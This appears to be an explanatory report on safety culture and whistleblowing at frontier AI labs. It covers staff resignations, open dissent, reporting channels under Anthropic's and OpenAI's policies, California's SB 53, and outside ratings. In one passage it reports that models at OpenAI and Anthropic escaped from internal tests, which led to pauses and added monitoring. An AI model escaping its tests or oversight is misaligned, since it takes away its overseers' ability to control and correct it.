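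Two senior colleagues publicly supported Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had only methods that "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour.

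### Resignations as evidence of a bad culture

The people who resigned often made sacrifices to do so, which makes it likely that they meant what they said. But a run of resignations does not necessarily mean that a lab has a bad culture. Coxon, for example, objected to private companies racing to build superintelligence at all, so better treatment of dissenters at Anthropic would presumably not have kept him there.

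Others who left gave reasons closer to workplace culture. Kokotajlo told Vox that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle human-level AI. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that the safety team faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Sutskever, by contrast, said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". He wrote this while OpenAI's standard exit terms still forbade criticism, so his praise is weak evidence.

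A rate of departure is more informative than a few farewell posts. Nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by August 2024, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Some of them may have left because they had better offers or lost interest when OpenAI broke up their team. It would help to know how many people left the rest of the company over the same period, and what the safety staff said in their exit interviews.

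The public also hears only from people who both leave and talk. Suppose 40 worried researchers leave one lab and 10 leave another, but the first lab has bound 38 of its 40 to silence. The public hears two critics from the first lab and ten from the second, and will probably conclude the second is worse. Worried staff who stay, because they need the salary or a visa or think they can do more good inside, don't show up in either count.

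Public rebukes from departing researchers are hard to use to compare Anthropic with OpenAI. Nolan notes that OpenAI had received most of them, while Anthropic had largely avoided them before Coxon. Anthropic's staff may have had less to complain about. Its severance agreements may also have kept some of them quiet until 2024, and people who considered it the most careful lab may have seen nowhere better to go.

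### Open criticism as evidence of a good culture

The posts by Hubinger and Marks seem to support the opposite inference, that a lab whose staff criticise it openly must be a good place to dissent. They are some evidence for it, because both men used their own names and posted while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that Nolan reports could approach $2 trillion. Few companies would welcome a senior employee saying at such a time that the company has no plan for its central problem.

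But much of what they said was close to Anthropic's own position. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said at Davos that AI was progressing too fast. Hubinger's estimate was also fairly close to ordinary opinion in the field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad. An employee takes a bigger risk by saying that a particular executive was wrong to release a particular model than by expressing views close to the company's own.

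Hubinger and Marks also lead teams, and Anthropic would find them hard to replace. Their freedom to speak is therefore little evidence of what a junior tester expects to happen if she objects to a launch. Freedom to speak one month also does not guarantee it the next, as Korbak's case at OpenAI may illustrate. It would be better evidence of a good culture if a few junior employees had criticised specific decisions and their careers had gone normally for a year or two afterwards.

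Hubinger and Marks described a serious problem, yet Anthropic was still building more powerful models. The company may have weighed their view and decided that if it stopped alone, a less careful competitor would simply take the lead. Coxon rejected that argument, while Hubinger evidently accepted enough of it to stay.

### When staff changed company policy

Staff have sometimes changed what a lab does. OpenAI rewrote its exit terms within about a week of Piper's report, whereas Leike's team asked for chips for months and mostly did not get them. The exit terms were embarrassing, affected every employee and were easy to fix, while more chips for safety research would have meant fewer for products. Labs are presumably more likely to act on objections that are easy to satisfy, so their response to those is a poor guide to how they would respond to an objection to a launch date.

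*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes wider influence by AI researchers and other employees. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

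Staff have an interest in claiming credit for such changes, and there are other explanations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions ultimately follow from how quickly its technology is advancing. People close to the companies said executives were also adapting to a political backlash. But a source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which is useful evidence of staff influence because the source disliked it. A White House official, however, praised the company as a partner.

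Researchers have this influence partly because so few people can do their jobs. Curi reports that competition for the best of them has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. Their scarcity gives their objections weight regardless of merit, so a company might give way to a star researcher's weak objection and ignore a strong one from a contractor who tests models. Similarly, Leike's team had the same case for its research after Sutskever left, but Kahn's sources said it had lost the only member with enough standing to win it computing power.

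A large number of signatories can partly make up for their low standing. In July 2026 employees of several frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Nolan reports more than 1,300 signatures and Curi more than 1,000. Korbak and his colleagues counted 394 OpenAI employees on a petition for slower development, which was probably this letter. If so, OpenAI employees were up to 30 per cent of the signatories.

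The effect of the letter is hard to isolate because it appeared in the same month as news that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped from internal tests. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, partly in response to the growing concern. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) describes only a pause in some evaluations while the companies added monitoring and safeguards. Whatever OpenAI had paused, on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than the best one it had released. This did not contradict the signatories' request, which was for the means to slow down, not an immediate halt.

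## Anonymous reporting channels and outside assessments

An employee who thinks her lab has skipped a safety step will usually raise it inside the company before resigning or signing an open letter. Outsiders can't see these internal reports, but they can read the company's rules for handling them, if published, and ratings from a few outside groups.

### One report through Anthropic's channel

Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy on managing catastrophic risks from its models. It mentioned the channel in the LessWrong post *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, well before it published the channel's rules. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic published them in December 2025, fourteen months after OpenAI published its own.

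Suppose an engineer at Anthropic discovers that a team switched off the monitoring of some internal AI agents for three weeks to speed up a project. Anthropic had described this monitoring in its last Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months to cover the dangers of its models. The draft of the next report doesn't mention the shutdown. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, even temporary ones, so the engineer may have found a breach.

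The engineer opens the reporting tool, which NAVEX, an outside company, supplies to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee who tried an earlier version wrote that the link worked from any device, even for people who had left the company. The tool gave the reporter a random password to log back in and answer questions. The engineer can therefore describe the gap, attach evidence and discuss it without giving her name.

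Somebody then has to decide whether her report concerns the RSP, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote. If it does, it goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive responsible for carrying out the RSP. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report is substantiated, and document the report and the investigation's findings. Every quarter it updates the board on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic tells the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

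Anthropic might respond to the engineer's report by describing the gap in the next Risk Report, and readers would not know that anyone had complained. Or the RSO, whose duties include interpreting the RSP, might decide that three weeks without monitoring was not noteworthy. In that case the board would learn of it in a quarterly update, but the public would not be told.

### The 2025 policy and its revision

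Under the December 2025 policy, a complaint about the RSO went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. Anthropic released a revision internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March (Anthropic, 2026). The revision let staff report by email, ask informally about possible breaches and choose among senior recipients. It also added the quarterly board updates and the possibility of public notice.

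The informal route may be the most useful of these changes. An engineer who isn't sure whether a three-week gap counts as a breach can ask before accusing anyone. But Anthropic guarantees anonymity only inside the reporting tool, so she would probably have to identify herself.

The RSP has changed several times since February. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises that at least one recipient of a report about the RSO's conduct will be a board member. This is better than sending the report to the president alone, although the promise does not exclude Daniela or Dario Amodei, who have both sat on the board. The July update also changed who sees Risk Reports. Anthropic used to have to show the fully unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance. It now has to show that version to at least 200 employees, and staff with regular clearance get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its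 growth and the sensitivity of some information, which seems reasonable, but fewer employees can now notice if something important is missing.

### What the channel does not cover

What an employee can report through the channel depends on what Anthropic commits to in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP). Suppose a colleague of the engineer thinks that Anthropic is about to train a model without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 2.2 of the RSP, in force in December 2025, still required safeguards to match a model's capabilities, so under that version the colleague could have reported going ahead without them as a breach.

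Version 3.0 turned many of these requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model. Outside those circumstances, the colleague would have to show that Anthropic broke a narrower promise. Version 3.0 also added new promises, including the one the engineer's complaint depends on, so the channel now covers more of Anthropic's disclosures, though less of its model development.

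The RSO also has a conflict of interest in the engineer's case, because the RSO and the chief executive approve each Risk Report. She would be telling the RSO that a document awaiting the RSO's approval is misleading. Anthropic lets her go instead to an executive who does not report to the RSO, but that person presumably reports to the chief executive, who also approves the report.

Anonymity has a practical limit too. If only four people knew that the monitoring was off, the RSO could guess who had complained. The employee who tried the channel conceded that little could be done about this beyond a strong promise not to retaliate.

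Anthropic's promise covers many kinds of adverse treatment besides dismissal, and it protects people who report in good faith but turn out to be wrong. However, it may be hard to enforce. AIWI warns in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that a company's internal policy usually gives employees no legal rights unless it explicitly creates them. Most American technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at will.

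The employee wrote that they had forgotten the name of the link and had to search for it, and that they stopped just before typing a report. In practice, they said, they would post a concern in an internal chat channel, and they were confident that colleagues would welcome even a grave one. This is decent evidence that one person felt safe, but someone willing to discuss the company's complaints system on a public forum is probably not the person who most needs it.

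### California's requirements

A California law, SB 53, may help the colleague where the RSP does not. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), developers of frontier models must give "covered" employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a good-faith belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company is violating the law. The developer must send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who made the report. The law also forbids retaliation against covered employees who take such concerns to the authorities.

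The law requires the danger to be specific, so Jacob Coxon's objection to the race between labs would probably not qualify. It also covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, although AIWI thinks OpenAI has opened its channel to everyone.

AIWI lists further duties under SB 53, including quarterly reports to officers and directors and a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. Anthropic's quarterly board updates are less voluntary than they look, since the law requires something similar.

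### AIWI's reviews

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) rates how much a company reveals about its channel separately from how good the channel is. A company reaches the first level of transparency by publishing its policy, and the second by publishing how often people use the channel and what happens to them. By December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached only the first level. AIWI reports that Anthropic informally gave METR some information about use of its channel during a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but AIWI does not give the figures. It also credits Anthropic with being the first frontier lab to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its channel.

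OpenAI's policy is broader than Anthropic's, covering breaches of law and company policy as well as AI safety. OpenAI (2026) describes an anonymous Integrity Line, which the company opened in April 2024, a month before the scandal over its exit agreements. OpenAI's Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some reports go to the board's audit committee. This arrangement could deter people from reporting, because company lawyers have to protect the company and a security team presumably also looks for leaks. An employee who has discussed a danger with an outside researcher might hesitate to report it to these teams.

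In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblowing policy with a 13-page one. AIWI had judged the old policy against international standards, with help from legal and governance scholars, and had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. It found that the new policy at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30. For complaints of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it also promises to check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

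The new policy has no appeal process and does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, although OpenAI might provide them anyway. AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team is from Legal or from executives. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI may not deserve much credit for the changes. AIWI's review was a preliminary reading of the policy and did not test whether OpenAI answers reports in two days.

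### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its index, which uses evidence collected up to 3 June, it scored whistleblowing policies on 29 items, such as whether people can appeal. Each item gets 0 to 10 points, and an item with no information gets 0. AIWI supported this part of the work. The scores for the three labs are:

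| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Monitoring and auditing of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Anthropic lost points on investigation because it sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or telling the reporter the outcome. OpenAI scored 0 for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies. Four months after the evidence cutoff, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni, who both say the company objected to how they dealt with such bodies.

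The overall scores are too close for the ranking to mean much. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, a feature that AIWI had credited to OpenAI's earlier policy. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's score to 5.6. Google got 10 on all four AI safety items, but the index lists their average as 9. An average of 10 would put Google first with 5.8. Google has not published its policy, so its score rests heavily on its own survey answers, which the institute could not verify. All three labs got 0 on every monitoring and auditing item, the items that would show whether a channel works.

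The index also covers reporting culture, for which the institute uses the term "psychological safety". The institute says a good lab would have at least one anonymised survey in which 70 per cent or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible retaliation case in the past two years. The index lists disputes at OpenAI and Google, and no such survey for either. One dispute involves an engineer who says Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google denies. For Anthropic, the index cites the lack of any publicly known retaliation case, the company's renunciation of non-disparagement clauses and its support for SB 53.

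A panel of outside experts then graded each company's governance and accountability, without fixed weights for different kinds of evidence. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google a C minus. These grades also reflect matters such as corporate structure, so they are not grades for psychological safety.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The harshest recent verdict on Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, addresses a different issue. Published on 18 November 2026, it accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, led the statement, and that more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The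 center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to Anthropic's safety branding before the company sold shares to the public.

The signatories judge Anthropic's strategy and make no claim about whether its employees can object. They mention employees only as one of the groups that the company courts with its reputation for safety. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after the institute's index ranked Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because Anthropic's overall grade was a C plus.

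Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Staff may have pushed for the pause, or executives may have decided on it themselves. A count of internal reports about release decisions, with the outcome of each, would help outsiders tell which happened.

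### Whether internal reporting is riskier

AIWI gives two figures that seem to show internal reporting is dangerous. In 2021, 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first reported inside their company. Among people in SEC-documented retaliation cases, 95 per cent had done so.

If both figures described the same 100 whistleblowers, 20 of whom suffered retaliation, then 75 of the 100 would have reported internally first, including 19 of the 20 who suffered retaliation. The retaliation rate would be about 25 per cent (19 of 75) for people who reported internally first and 4 per cent (1 of 25) for everyone else, which would make internal reporting look about six times as dangerous.

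But the two figures describe different groups, so such rates can't be calculated from them. One group is people whose cases succeeded, and the other is people who suffered retaliation, whether or not their cases succeeded. Neither includes the many employees who tell a manager about a problem, see it fixed and never contact the SEC. If 95 per cent of employees who raise concerns start internally, which is quite plausible, they would make up 95 per cent of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

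AIWI's advice to see a lawyer before reporting anything serious has a stronger legal basis. The Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation provisions of the federal Dodd-Frank Act protect people who report to the SEC, but not those who report only inside their company.

### What zero reports would mean

As with Edmondson's hospital units, an announcement that nobody had used Anthropic's channel all year would not by itself show whether staff had nothing to report or did not trust the channel.

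Very different labs can receive the same number of reports. In one hypothetical lab, staff notice a single breach, and there is a 40 per cent chance that somebody reports it. In another, they notice ten but are afraid, so each has only a 5 per cent chance of being reported. If the chances are independent, both labs have about a 60 per cent chance of receiving no reports. Reports may also be absent for a better reason, because staff sort out breaches in ordinary conversation, as the employee who tried Anthropic's channel expected to do.

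It would help to know how many breaches were discovered in other ways. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found several small lapses, including a set of evaluations finished three days late. So there were breaches to report that year, even if nobody reported them, although few people would use an anonymous hotline to report a three-day delay. Anthropic now promises to have a third party review, roughly once a year, whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. If the reviewers also asked which lapses staff already knew about, and how many of those staff had reported, outsiders would have a much better measure of trust than the number of reports.
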